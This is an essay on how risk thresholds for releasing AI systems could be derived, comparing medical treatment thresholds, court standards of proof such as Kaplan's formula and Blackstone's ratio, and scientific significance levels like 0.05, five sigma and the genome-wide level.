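Like a limit on marginal risk, a threshold derived for each release does not cap the total risk across releases. If 70 systems each have an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that all of them are safe is 0.99^70, or about 49.5%, so the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 50%. Several companies that each release several models a year might together reach 70 releases in a few years.

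The formula may still be right. Suppose each of the 70 systems has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe. Each release then has an expected gain of about $50 billion, so the whole series has an expected gain of about $3.5 trillion and a 30% chance of at least one $10 trillion disaster. Someone who judges only by expected value would accept this. Others might refuse because they are unwilling to judge losses of that size by their average, or because they think the first disaster would end later benefits, in which case L should have included the loss of those benefits.

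Society could instead set a limit on the total risk and divide it among the releases. To keep the chance of any failure across 70 releases below 1%, each system would need a probability of being unsafe of less than about 1 in 7,000.

The failures may not be independent. If the systems share a training method that may have a hidden flaw, they are more likely to be all safe or all unsafe, so the chance of at least one failure is lower than 50%. A developer that learned from an early failure could also stop, but it could not count on that failure being small.

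Unlike a fixed 1% threshold, a derived threshold limits the total risk when a company splits a release into smaller updates. Suppose a company splits its $100 billion release into ten updates, each worth $10 billion and each able to cause the full $10 trillion loss. A fixed threshold allows each update a 1% chance of disaster, so the company can take almost ten times the risk for the same total benefit. If the company recalculates the threshold for each update, the limit falls to about 0.1% per update, or about 1% for all ten. The limit becomes too lenient again if the company credits each update with the value of the whole product instead of only the value that update adds.

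### Why set a threshold in advance?

The threshold looks redundant. Calculating it requires B and L, and applying it requires p. Anyone who has all three could compare the expected values directly and would always reach the same decision as the threshold gives.

A threshold adds little when one person has all the figures, but in an organisation different people supply them. The staff who test a system can estimate the probability that it is unsafe, but they have no special knowledge of its economic benefits or authority to decide how much a disaster matters. A threshold lets somebody else answer those questions first. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* describes a similar division of work in the original medical rule. Analysts were to calculate the threshold for each disease from typical values for the population before doctors saw any patients, leaving the doctor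 to judge the probability of disease.

A threshold set in advance is also harder to rationalise away, as Koessler and colleagues argue. Suppose testers report a 3% chance that the system in the example is unsafe. A manager who wants to release it could increase the estimated benefits to $400 billion, which would raise the threshold to 3.8%. If the company had already published B and L, it would at least have to explain the change.

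But fixing the threshold does not prevent bias in p. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) discusses an earlier study in which 553 medical practitioners judged four clinical scenarios and widely overestimated the probability of disease, both before and after seeing test results. A developer eager to release a product might instead underestimate p. Having people with no stake in the release estimate p may therefore matter as much as having a threshold.

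A fixed threshold can also become outdated. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that the right threshold changes with the patient's condition, because withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill. Similarly, a threshold that suits a chatbot would not suit the same model once it controls industrial equipment. A developer could handle this by keeping the formula fixed and reviewing B and L on set dates, before new test results arrive.

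It is less clear that formal analysis leads to better outcomes. Albert describes a 1974 study in which it brought decisions closer to people's stated values, but the study did not show that patients did any better. *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, by Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, makes the more modest claim that the method reduces some of the bias of intuitive judgement and gives a team a common reference point for discussion. It also reports the critics' point that a good decision can still turn out badly, so results are a poor guide to whether the method helped. If disasters are rare, a developer could use a bad threshold for years and see only good results.

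### Value judgements in the inputs

Even the thrombosis example contains moral assumptions. Habbema counts a death from treatment as being as bad as a death from lack of treatment. A doctor who thought it twice as bad to kill a patient with a drug would double the harm in the calculation, which would raise the threshold from 11% to 20%. Medical evidence can't settle which of them is right. The same disagreement could arise over AI, between people who think causing a disaster is worse than failing to deliver a cure and people who count only the lives lost.

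Estimating a $10 trillion loss involves more such judgements, because somebody has to put a price on deaths and on damage to institutions. Dollars may also be the wrong unit. Albert notes that most people would rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $200 or nothing, so a sum of money differs from its value to a person. If each dollar of a catastrophic loss mattered twice as much as a dollar of ordinary benefit, the threshold in the example would fall from 1% to 0.5%.

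Medicine has not settled how to set the threshold in 50 years. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that the threshold varies with the weight that individual clinicians and patients give to risks and benefits, and that there is no consensus on the best way to determine it. Albert writes that a doctor's values may differ from the patient's, and that the patient has a veto when the two cannot agree. People exposed to an AI system usually have no such veto.

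So the formula makes value judgements visible, but it cannot replace them. Albert gives an example from cancer screening, where a test for hidden blood cost about $1. A 1975 analysis found that giving everyone a sixth test in a row would cost about $47 million for each additional cancer it detected. The analysis could not show whether that was too much, but anyone who recommended six tests would now have to justify that cost.

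Nixon and colleagues think the formula's main limitation is that users must first specify every cost and benefit, so they work backwards from the probability to what the costs would have to be. If a patient has a 20% chance of disease, treatment is worthwhile only if failing to treat a sick patient is at least four times as bad as treating a healthy one.

Nixon and colleagues' main example is a 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has about a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be justified only if under-treatment were about 16 times as bad as over-treatment. They judge that under-treatment is probably worse for her health, but not 16 times worse, and that public health and money both favour waiting. They recommend waiting, although they don't quantify the harm from antibiotic resistance.

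The same calculation works for a developer that refuses to name a threshold. If it believes a system has a 2% chance of being unsafe and releases it anyway, the decision makes sense only if the loss would be at most 49 times the gain. Albert cautions that doctors' choices sometimes reveal inconsistent values, so a single decision is weak evidence of what a company believes. It is still useful to ask the company whether it accepts that ratio. If a critic thinks the loss would be 1,000 times the gain, the critic's threshold is 0.1%, and more tests will resolve the dispute only if they move the estimate below 0.1% or above 2%.

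## Do courts derive their standards of proof or settle them by custom?

Courts used confidence thresholds long before AI developers did. A standard of proof is how sure a judge or jury must be of the facts before ruling against someone, and American courts have three main ones. In most civil cases, the person who sues must prove a claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than false. Some civil cases where more than money is at stake, such as those involving accusations of fraud, require a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence. In criminal trials, the prosecution must meet the highest standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A developer with a safety case is like a prosecutor because it must prove its claim before anyone acts on it.

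### How judges justify the standards

The standard of proof decided the outcome of the U.S. Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970). A judge had found that a 12-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and the boy faced up to six years in a training school. New York required only a preponderance of the evidence in juvenile cases, and the judge admitted that the proof might not meet the criminal standard. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt when a state charges an adult or a child with a criminal act.

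Justice Harlan agreed and wrote separately to explain why standards differ. A court can never be certain what happened, so it will sometimes convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. A stricter standard leads to fewer wrongful convictions but more wrongful acquittals. Harlan argued that the choice of standard should reflect the "comparative social disutility" of the two errors, meaning how much harm each does. In a lawsuit over money, a mistaken verdict for either side is about equally bad, so a preponderance of the evidence is enough. In a criminal trial, Harlan thought it far worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty. He gave no figures and called the names of the standards "quantitatively imprecise".

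This reasoning came long after the standards. The Court's main opinion cites a legal treatise that dates the phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" to about 1798, and Harlan remarked that the Court had never needed to rule on it because the states had accepted it so completely. Scholars disagree about whether the phrase made convictions harder or easier than under earlier rules. So judges took the criminal standard from custom, and the comparison of errors explains why it was worth keeping.

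In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), however, the U.S. Supreme Court used the comparison to choose a standard. Texas wanted to confine Frank Addington in a mental hospital indefinitely. The Court ruled that a preponderance of the evidence was not enough, because a person who is wrongly confined may suffer much more than the state would from failing to confine him. But it did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because doctors and relatives can often get a mistaken confinement corrected, and a severely ill person who goes free without treatment suffers too. The Court set clear and convincing evidence as the minimum and left states free to demand more.

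The Court also argued, less convincingly, that psychiatric diagnosis is too uncertain for a state to meet the criminal standard. If confining a healthy person is bad enough to justify a very high standard, poor evidence is a reason to confine fewer people rather than to lower the standard. The argument works only if leaving ill people untreated is also very harmful, in which case comparing the harms of the two errors already supports a lower standard. The same problem applies when developers object that nobody can yet prove an AI system safe to a high standard.

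### Kaplan's formula

Harlan cited a 1968 article by John Kaplan, a law professor, who had turned the comparison of errors into a formula. The course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* set it out. If D<sub>i</sub> is the harm of convicting an innocent person and D<sub>g</sub> the harm of acquitting a guilty one, the jury should convict when the probability of guilt, P, meets this condition:

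P > 1 / (1 + D<sub>g</sub>/D<sub>i</sub>).

Pauker and Kassirer published the same rule for doctors seven years later. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as harmful as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The course notes suggest why a threshold of 0.5 might suit civil cases. When someone has been injured, a court cannot undo the loss, and if it refuses compensation, the injured person bears it. In a criminal case, however, the court can choose to punish nobody.

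But the two sides in a civil case do not always have the same amount to lose. An injured person without savings may need the money much more than an insurance company does, and Kaplan's formula would then give a threshold below 0.5. Courts keep the usual standard anyway, because they set it for a whole class of cases. The Supreme Court said in 1982 that a standard of proof must be "calibrated in advance", since both sides need to know how the law divides the risk of error between them.

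A good reason not to let jurors recalculate the standard of proof is that a juror who learns that the defendant has a long criminal record may decide that a wrongful conviction would do little harm, and so convict on weaker evidence. Kaplan approved of keeping such records from jurors for this reason. Yet he wanted jurors to know about mandatory minimum sentences, because the severity of the punishment affects the harm of a mistake. According to the course notes, these positions are inconsistent.

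### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Many lawyers have taken this to mean that jurors should be at least 91% sure before they convict. Judge Jack Weinstein of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York reasoned this way in *United States v. Fatico* (1978) and put Blackstone's standard at "somewhat more than 90%".

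DeKay showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) that a standard of proof can't be inferred from Blackstone's ratio. Taken literally, Blackstone's ratio compares how many errors of each kind occur, while Kaplan's compares how bad each kind is. The number of errors depends on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell them from the innocent, so the same threshold can produce any ratio of errors.

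Suppose two courts each try 1,000 people and convict whenever the jury puts the probability of guilt above 91%. The figures are invented, and the juries' probabilities are assumed to be accurate.

| | Court A | Court B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of guilt | 95% for 900 defendants, 10% for 100 | 99% for 500 defendants, 80% for 500 |
| Innocent people convicted | 45 | 5 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 10 | 400 |

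Jurors in Court A and Court B apply the same standard of proof, but Court A convicts more innocent people than it frees guilty people, while Court B frees 80 guilty people for each innocent person it convicts.

Court A could reach Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio by acquitting about a third of its 900 likely-guilty defendants at random. That would spare about 15 innocent people and free nearly 290 guilty ones, or 19 for each innocent person spared. Anyone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should reject that trade. DeKay concludes that the mistake lies in aiming for any ratio of errors, not in using probability thresholds.

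Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio fits a 91% standard of proof in borderline cases. If each defendant in a group has a 10/11 chance of being guilty, acquitting them all frees ten guilty people for every innocent one.

Likewise, a 99% confidence threshold in a safety case does not mean that one in a hundred released systems will be unsafe. The share will be much lower if the estimates are accurate and most systems exceed the threshold by a wide margin.

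Even if Blackstone's ratio is about harm, he gave no calculation to support it, and others have chosen very different numbers. Weinstein's opinion in *Fatico* quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who would rather free a thousand sinners than kill one innocent person, and an evidence treatise that used ninety-nine to mean an indefinite number. If these numbers are treated as ratios of harm, Kaplan's formula gives thresholds of about 99.9% and 99%. The Book of Exodus forbids killing the innocent without giving any ratio. *n Guilty Men* suggests one could read this as placing an infinite value on an innocent life. The threshold would then be 100%, so no court could convict anyone.

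### The numbers judges give

Weinstein also asked the judges in his district to put percentages on the standards. Nearly all put a preponderance at just over 50%. Nine of the ten gave figures for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, ranging from 76% to 95%, and the tenth said he could not estimate it numerically. One judge put "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence at 90%, above his 85% for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which is supposed to be the strictest standard.

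Thresholds of 76% and 95% differ more than they appear to, because under Kaplan's formula the first implies that a wrongful conviction is about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and the second implies that it is 19 times as bad.

Averages from larger surveys agree closely. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports answers from 124 judges, mostly from state courts, and compares them with surveys by Simon around 1970 and McCauliff in 1982. The average for proof beyond a reasonable doubt was 90.1% in the new survey, 90.3% in McCauliff's and about 89% in Simon's. The new survey's averages for the other two standards were 73.4% for clear and convincing evidence and 54.4% for a preponderance. The judges disagreed more about clear and convincing evidence than about the other two standards.

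Judges might give answers near 90% because they learned Blackstone's phrase at law school or like round numbers, so an average of 90% does not confirm that a ten-to-one ratio is correct. Averages also hide some odd responses. About a third of the judges in Simon's survey put the criminal standard at 100%, which no real evidence could meet. They may have been stating an ideal rather than describing how they decide cases.

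Simon also asked judges how sure they would need to be to convict someone of each of 14 crimes, from forgery to murder, and found that their answers differed only slightly between crimes. This could mean that judges apply a customary level without weighing the consequences. The result could also be consistent with Kaplan's formula. Convicting an innocent person does more harm when the crime is murder than when it is forgery, but letting a guilty person go free may also do more harm, so the ratio between the two harms could stay about the same.

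### Why juries get no number

The evidence that numbers might help jurors is fairly good. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* describes an experiment in which students acted as jurors. Changing the legal wording of the standard had no effect on their verdicts, but when the researchers expressed the standard as a percentage, such as 51%, 71% or 91%, higher percentages led to more acquittals. Saunders argued in 2005 that vague standards deny defendants equal protection, because two juries could see the same facts and reach different verdicts only because they interpret the words differently.

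Courts still refuse to give jurors a percentage, partly because the public might find one hard to accept. Kaplan considered a threshold of 99.5% and objected that it would sound like permission to convict one innocent person in 200. The U.S. Supreme Court worried in *Winship* that the criminal law would lose its moral force if people doubted whether the convicted were guilty. But juries using an imprecise standard also convict innocent people, and the imprecision makes it harder to say how many such errors the law accepts.

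Another reason is that jurors may be unable to measure their own certainty. In 2004, an appeals court in Washington, D.C. overturned a robbery finding that rested on one eyewitness, who had rated her certainty as seven or eight out of ten. The majority compared her rating with Simon's survey of judges. The dissenting judge called efforts to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He had a point, since a witness's certainty is not the probability that the defendant is guilty.

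Not all of these objections apply to AI. A regulator's staff can learn to work with probabilities, and they need to compare many safety cases, whereas a jury usually decides only one case. But they would also have to turn expert judgement into numbers, and training does not guarantee that those numbers would be accurate.

### Deterrence and harmless conduct

Kaplan's formula applies when the defendant is already in court. In 2012, the legal economist Louis Kaplow argued that the standard of proof also affects what people do beforehand. If courts require less evidence, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless ones that might look suspicious. The best standard balances these effects, so it need not match any fixed probability of guilt.

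Suppose a regulator could fine firms for price-fixing on weaker evidence than it needs now. The change would prevent ten harmful agreements a year that cost the public $1 million each, but it would also scare firms away from 50 harmless joint projects worth $100,000 each. The public would gain $10 million and lose $5 million, so the weaker standard would be better. If the projects were worth $300,000 each, the public would lose $15 million, and the regulator should keep the stricter standard. The calculation does not use the probability that any particular firm is guilty.

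Deterrence also gives no obvious support to Blackstone's ten to one. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) notes that economic theory predicts that convicting the innocent damages deterrence as much as acquitting the guilty. Someone considering a crime compares the chance of punishment if they commit it with the chance if they don't. If those chances are 60% and 10%, the deterrent is the 50-point gap between them. Raising the 10% to 15% or lowering the 60% to 55% would reduce the gap to 45 points. The case for treating a wrongful conviction as ten times worse must therefore rest on something else, such as the injustice to the person convicted.

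The main difficulty with using Kaplow's argument in criminal trials is that the standard that deters best might require courts to imprison people who are probably innocent. The argument is more persuasive for fines and other civil penalties, though courts would need evidence of how people respond to different standards, which is hard to get.

A threshold for releasing AI systems would influence behaviour too. Developers might test their systems more thoroughly, or abandon useful projects that they expect to fail a review. A calculation based on the gains and losses from one finished system leaves these effects out.

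### When a high probability is not enough

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen devised an example often called the gatecrasher. The organisers of a rodeo count 1,000 spectators but know that only 499 paid. They pick one at random and sue him for the ticket price. There is a 50.1% chance that he did not pay, so they seem to have met the preponderance standard, but most people would say they have proved nothing about him. If the organisers could win this case, they could win the same case against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

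The probability is higher in the blue bus example, where a bus injures someone who cannot identify it and the only evidence is that one company runs 80% of the buses that could have been responsible. Lawyers call this naked statistical evidence because it is a general proportion, with nothing specific to the defendant. Shaviro's *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* discusses a legal rule that would deny the injured person compensation.

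Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that people had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematical methods in trials. He thought the methods would conflict too much with other values for courts to use them generally, even if they made verdicts more accurate. He also worried that numbers could overwhelm evidence that is harder to quantify.

Shaviro replies that, if errors against either side are equally bad, ruling for the injured person in the blue bus case minimises the risk of an unjust decision. In 100 such accidents, a court that always held the main bus company responsible would be wrong about 20 times, compared with about 80 times for a court that always refused compensation. A judge who objects to the statistical verdict therefore has to explain why making four times as many mistakes would be fairer.

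One possible explanation is that the statistic would be the same whether or not the company's bus caused this accident, while an eyewitness's report would probably have been different if another company's bus had been there. But this does not make the eyewitness more reliable. If she identifies buses correctly 80% of the time, a court that trusts her could make as many mistakes as one that relies on the statistic.

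Incentives better explain why courts don't rely on market share alone. If they did, the largest company would pay for every accident in which the vehicle was unidentified, and its smaller competitors would pay for none, so the competitors would have less reason to drive carefully. Making each company pay in proportion to its share would avoid this, but courts usually have to find a defendant either liable or not.

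A safety case could have a similar weakness. Suppose a developer argues that its new model is safe because none of the previous 200 models caused a catastrophe. That record would be the same even if the new model had a dangerous flaw that the others lacked. A reviewer need not worry about treating the model unfairly, but should still ask for evidence that would probably look different if the model were unsafe.

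### What the cost of errors can settle

Courts can derive the order of their standards of proof from how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly imprisoning someone is much worse than wrongly acquitting them, and mistakes in an ordinary money dispute are about equally bad for both sides, there is reason to demand more proof for a conviction than for damages. This holds whether wrongful imprisonment is five or fifty times as bad as wrongful acquittal.

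The exact levels depend on that number, and courts have never agreed on one. Custom also partly determines how many levels there are. Weinstein treated "clear, unequivocal and convincing" evidence as a fourth standard between the intermediate and criminal ones, and put it at about 80%.

A regulator could use the same reasoning to defend a higher confidence threshold for an AI system that might kill thousands of people than for one that might lose its users some money. The legal precedent would not help the regulator choose between 99% and 99.9%.

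## Why do scientists use 0.05 and five sigma, and can such levels be derived?

Scientists, unlike courts, usually state their standard of proof as a number. A researcher testing a drug starts from a null hypothesis, typically that the drug has no effect. The researcher then calculates a p-value, the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is no higher than a limit called the significance level, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and calls the result significant. The usual level is 0.05, or 1 in 20. Particle physicists require about 3 in 10 million before they claim a discovery, and geneticists who search the whole genome require 5 in 100 million.

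A researcher can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, for example by declaring a useless drug effective. A Type II error is missing a real effect. The significance level is the chance of a Type I error when the null hypothesis is true. With the same amount of data, a stricter level means fewer Type I errors and more Type II errors.

At the 0.05 level, about 5% of tests will give a significant result when there is no real effect. The share of significant results that are wrong can be much higher. If researchers tested 1,000 useless drugs at this level, about 50 would pass, and every one of those results would be wrong.

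### The origin of 0.05

The 0.05 level comes from Fisher's textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925). The standard deviation measures how widely results spread, and Fisher noted that chance produces a result about two or more standard deviations from the mean 1 time in 20. He found it "convenient to take this point as a limit". A limit of 2.5 standard deviations would have been nearly as convenient and would have made the customary level 0.012.

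Fisher later rejected the idea of a single level for every case. He wrote that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" (quoted in Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues, 2018, *Justify your alpha*). He thought a scientist should consider each case in light of the evidence and his own ideas.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, treated the significance level as a balance between two errors, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one. They doubted that a test could show whether any particular hypothesis was true, but it could still serve as a rule of behaviour. Someone who followed the rule over many cases would reject true hypotheses no more than, say, once in a hundred times. They compared choosing the level to a court's choice between risking wrongful convictions and risking wrongful acquittals. Mathematics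 can show how to control the two risks, but the balance between them "must be left to the investigator". An investigator who uses their method with Fisher's 0.05 has not weighed those risks.

### Five sigma in particle physics

Physicists claim a new particle only if the probability that chance would produce a signal at least as strong as theirs is at most 2.87 in 10 million. This corresponds to five sigma, or five standard deviations. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) calls this threshold a convention that reflects experience rather than a derivation from first principles.

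There is a calculation behind the five-sigma threshold. In the 1960s, physicists looked for new particles as bumps in graphs, and many of the particles they announced turned out not to exist. Rosenfeld estimated in 1968 that the field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Chance produces a four-sigma bump about once in 32,000 tries, so physicists could expect about three a year even if there were no new particles. They could expect a five-sigma bump only about once in 35 years. The more places physicists search, the more likely they are to find something impressive by chance, which they call the look-elsewhere effect.

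Grosso and colleagues also describe a computer program that tested physicists by hiding a real graph among a hundred graphs simulated with no particle present. The first experimenter to use it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed the rest, including his own real one.

Rosenfeld's calculation still requires a judgment about how many false discoveries are tolerable, but the result barely depends on it. At 100,000 bumps a year, tolerating one false alarm every ten years implies a level of about 4.75 sigma, and tolerating only one a century implies about 5.2. This makes five sigma much easier to defend than 0.05, at least for the searches of the 1960s.

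It is harder to defend as a rule for every experiment. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, lists four traditional arguments for it:

- Many three- and four-sigma signals have disappeared when physicists collected more data.
- Physicists search in many places.
- Surprising claims need stronger evidence because they were less plausible to begin with.
- Physicists may have underestimated errors in their equipment or assumptions. If the true uncertainty is twice the estimate, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and chance would produce it about 20,000 times more often.

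The first argument still applies. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes a more recent signal that reached 3.9 sigma in one experiment and 3.4 in another, then disappeared with more data. But Lyons points out that the strength of the other three arguments varies between experiments. For example, an experiment that measures a single quantity needs no correction for searching in many places. He suggests three sigma for a process that established theory already predicts, seven for a new family of particles, and more than eight for neutrinos that travel faster than light. He offers these figures to start a discussion. They too are judgements, but he gives reasons for each that a critic can dispute.

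Physicists can now calculate one part of the correction. When the ATLAS experiment found the Higgs boson, the signal was 5.9 sigma at the mass where it appeared. Allowing for every other mass in the search range made a chance result about 100 times more probable and reduced the signal to 5.1 sigma. Grosso and colleagues would apply the five-sigma rule after this correction and leave the remaining margin to cover the searches that nobody can count.

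A fixed level also works badly with large amounts of data. In an example from Lyons, physicists expect 1 event if there is no new particle and 10 if there is. They observe 10, which exceeds five sigma and matches what the new particle would produce. They then run the experiment ten times as long, so the expected numbers rise to 10 and 100. If they observe 31 events, the result again exceeds five sigma, but 31 is so far below 100 that the data strongly favour the theory without the particle.

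Physicists use a much weaker standard, 95% confidence, to claim that a particle does not exist at a given mass. Grosso and colleagues explain that a mistake here does little damage, because someone will probably find the particle later. A safety case also claims that something is absent, namely a danger, but people may discover a mistake in it through a disaster. A developer who adopts 95% from scientific practice is therefore using a level that physicists accept because their mistakes do little harm.

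### The genome-wide level

Geneticists have derived their level more explicitly. In a genome-wide association study, they test many genetic variants for a link with a disease. If they tested a million independent variants at the 0.05 level and none had any effect, they would still get about 50,000 significant results. So they divide 0.05 by a million, which gives 5 in 100 million and keeps the chance of even one false positive across the whole study to about 5%. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits Risch and Merikangas with proposing this level.

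The million is an estimate of the number of independent tests. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so tests of them partly repeat each other. According to *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource*, testing all the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounts to about 150 independent tests in people of European descent. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes about 900,000 independent tests.

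The genome-wide level depends on the data used. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) used British genetic data to estimate a level of about 7.2 in 100 million. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* counted 431,896 independent tests in its own data, so it used about 12 in 100 million. The genome-wide level is derived in one respect, since it changes with the number of tests, but geneticists still divide Fisher's 0.05 to get it. If they had started from 0.01, the same reasoning would have led to 1 in 100 million.

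AI developers would need a similar correction if they kept retesting slightly changed versions of an unsafe model, since each test is another chance to pass by luck.

### The proposal to use 0.005

Many published findings in psychology have failed when other researchers repeated the studies. Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering the usual level for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005, partly because a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence. They measured evidence by the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect is real than if it isn't. They calculated that a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor between 14 and 26.

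Their other argument concerned false positives. Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which only 100 are true, and their studies detect every true one. At the 0.05 level they would also get 50 false positives, so a third of their significant results would be wrong. At 0.005 they would get 5, and the share would fall below 5%.

Lakens and colleagues agreed that 0.05 should not be universal but called 0.005 "equally arbitrary". The Bayes factors depend on which hypotheses the researcher compares, and the proposal gives no reason why a factor of 14 to 26 should be enough. Nobody has good data on what share of tested hypotheses are true. This matters because if half of them were true, the 0.05 level would already keep the share of wrong results below 5%.

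The evidence from repeated studies for a 0.005 threshold was also weaker than it looked. In a large psychology project, 23 of 47 findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 11 of 45 findings with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. But that comparison had a p-value of 0.015, so it would not have counted as significant under the 0.005 threshold. Some of the difference could also come from researchers adjusting their analysis until they got a p-value below 0.05. With the stricter threshold, a typical study would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which would leave less money for repeating other people's work.

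Lakens and colleagues recommended that researchers choose their own significance level and justify it before they collect data. This would let the level fit the problem, but also let a researcher who wants a positive result find reasons for a lenient level. They also suggested that other scientists review the choice in advance, which would help if the reviewers were willing to reject bad justifications.

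### Choosing the level that costs least

According to Lakens and colleagues, researchers would ideally set the significance level by weighing costs and benefits. Suppose a developer has a safety test on which unsafe systems score 0 on average and safe ones score 3. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The null hypothesis is that the system is unsafe, so a Type I error means releasing an unsafe system and a Type II error means withholding a safe one. Half the systems tested are unsafe.

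The developer wants the pass mark with the lowest expected cost. Raising the pass mark stops more unsafe systems but also more safe ones. The cost is lowest where a slight increase would save exactly as much as it loses. If R is the cost of a Type I error divided by the cost of a Type II error, this happens at a pass mark of

1.5 + ln(R)/3,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The significance level is the share of unsafe systems that score above the mark.

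| Cost of releasing an unsafe system, relative to withholding a safe one | Pass mark | Significance level | Safe systems withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 10 times as high | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 100 times as high | 3.04 | 0.12% | 51% |

If releasing an unsafe system is ten times as bad as withholding a safe one, a developer who kept to 0.05 out of habit would do much worse than one who used 0.012. Out of 1,000 systems, the first developer would release 25 unsafe ones and withhold 44 safe ones, for a total harm of 294 if withholding a safe system counts as 1. The second would release 6 unsafe ones and withhold 116 safe ones, for a total of about 175.

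The formula for gains and losses would give a threshold of 1 in 11, or about 9%, which is the probability that a system scoring exactly at the pass mark is unsafe. The 1.2% is instead the chance that an unsafe system passes, but the two calculations lead to the same decisions.

No single level can suit every test, even when everyone agrees on how bad each kind of error would be, because the best level also depends on how common unsafe systems are and how much data the developer collects. If only a tenth of the systems were unsafe, the level in the middle row would rise from 1.2% to about 6%. If the developer instead collected four times as much data, doubling the gap between the average scores relative to their spread, the level would fall to about 0.04%.

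### What a derived level would mean for drug approval

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) did this calculation for the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. The customary level in drug trials is 2.5%, which they say came from other industries, particularly manufacturing.

They assumed that a drug is equally likely to work or to have only side effects. They estimated the harm of approving a useless drug from national data on injuries caused by medical treatment, which gave 0.07 on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death. They set the harm of rejecting a good drug equal to the severity of the disease it would have treated, which they estimated from deaths and years of disability. They also counted the harm of the trial itself, since some patients take a useless drug and everyone else waits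 longer for a good one. They then found the trial size and significance level that together minimised the expected harm.

| Disease | Severity | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The best level for pancreatic cancer is about eleven times the customary 2.5%, because patients who will probably die soon have little to lose from a useless drug and much to gain from a good one. For prostate cancer, which already has effective treatments, the best level is about half the customary one. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives levels of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

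Montazerhodjat and Lo also calculated what kind of disease would justify a standard trial with a 2.5% significance level and a 90% chance of detecting a good drug. Such a trial would be the best choice for a disease with a severity of 0.02 that affects about 17,500 people, but few of the diseases that regulators worry about are that mild and rare.

The results are a good argument against using one level for every disease, but the exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works is 60% instead of 50%, the best level rises from 27.9% to 51.2%, and the FDA would approve more than half of the useless drugs that companies tested. The calculation also uses the same figure for side effects for every drug, although the authors say that earlier trials could provide a better one. A lenient level might also encourage companies to test drugs they have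 little faith in, which would make the 50% assumption too optimistic.

Regulators can improve the estimate of whether a drug works by formally combining new trial results with earlier evidence, and the FDA has drafted guidance on trials that do this. The draft treats the starting probability as information from before the study, while others call it a subjective belief. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports the FDA's approach. Such an estimate would be harder for an AI developer to make for a new kind of system, because there are fewer comparable cases to learn from.

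### Can scientists leave the values to someone else?

These calculations require value judgements about how bad each kind of error would be, and many scientists would rather not make them. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they must. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison should require much stronger evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so Rudner concluded that making ethical judgements is too.

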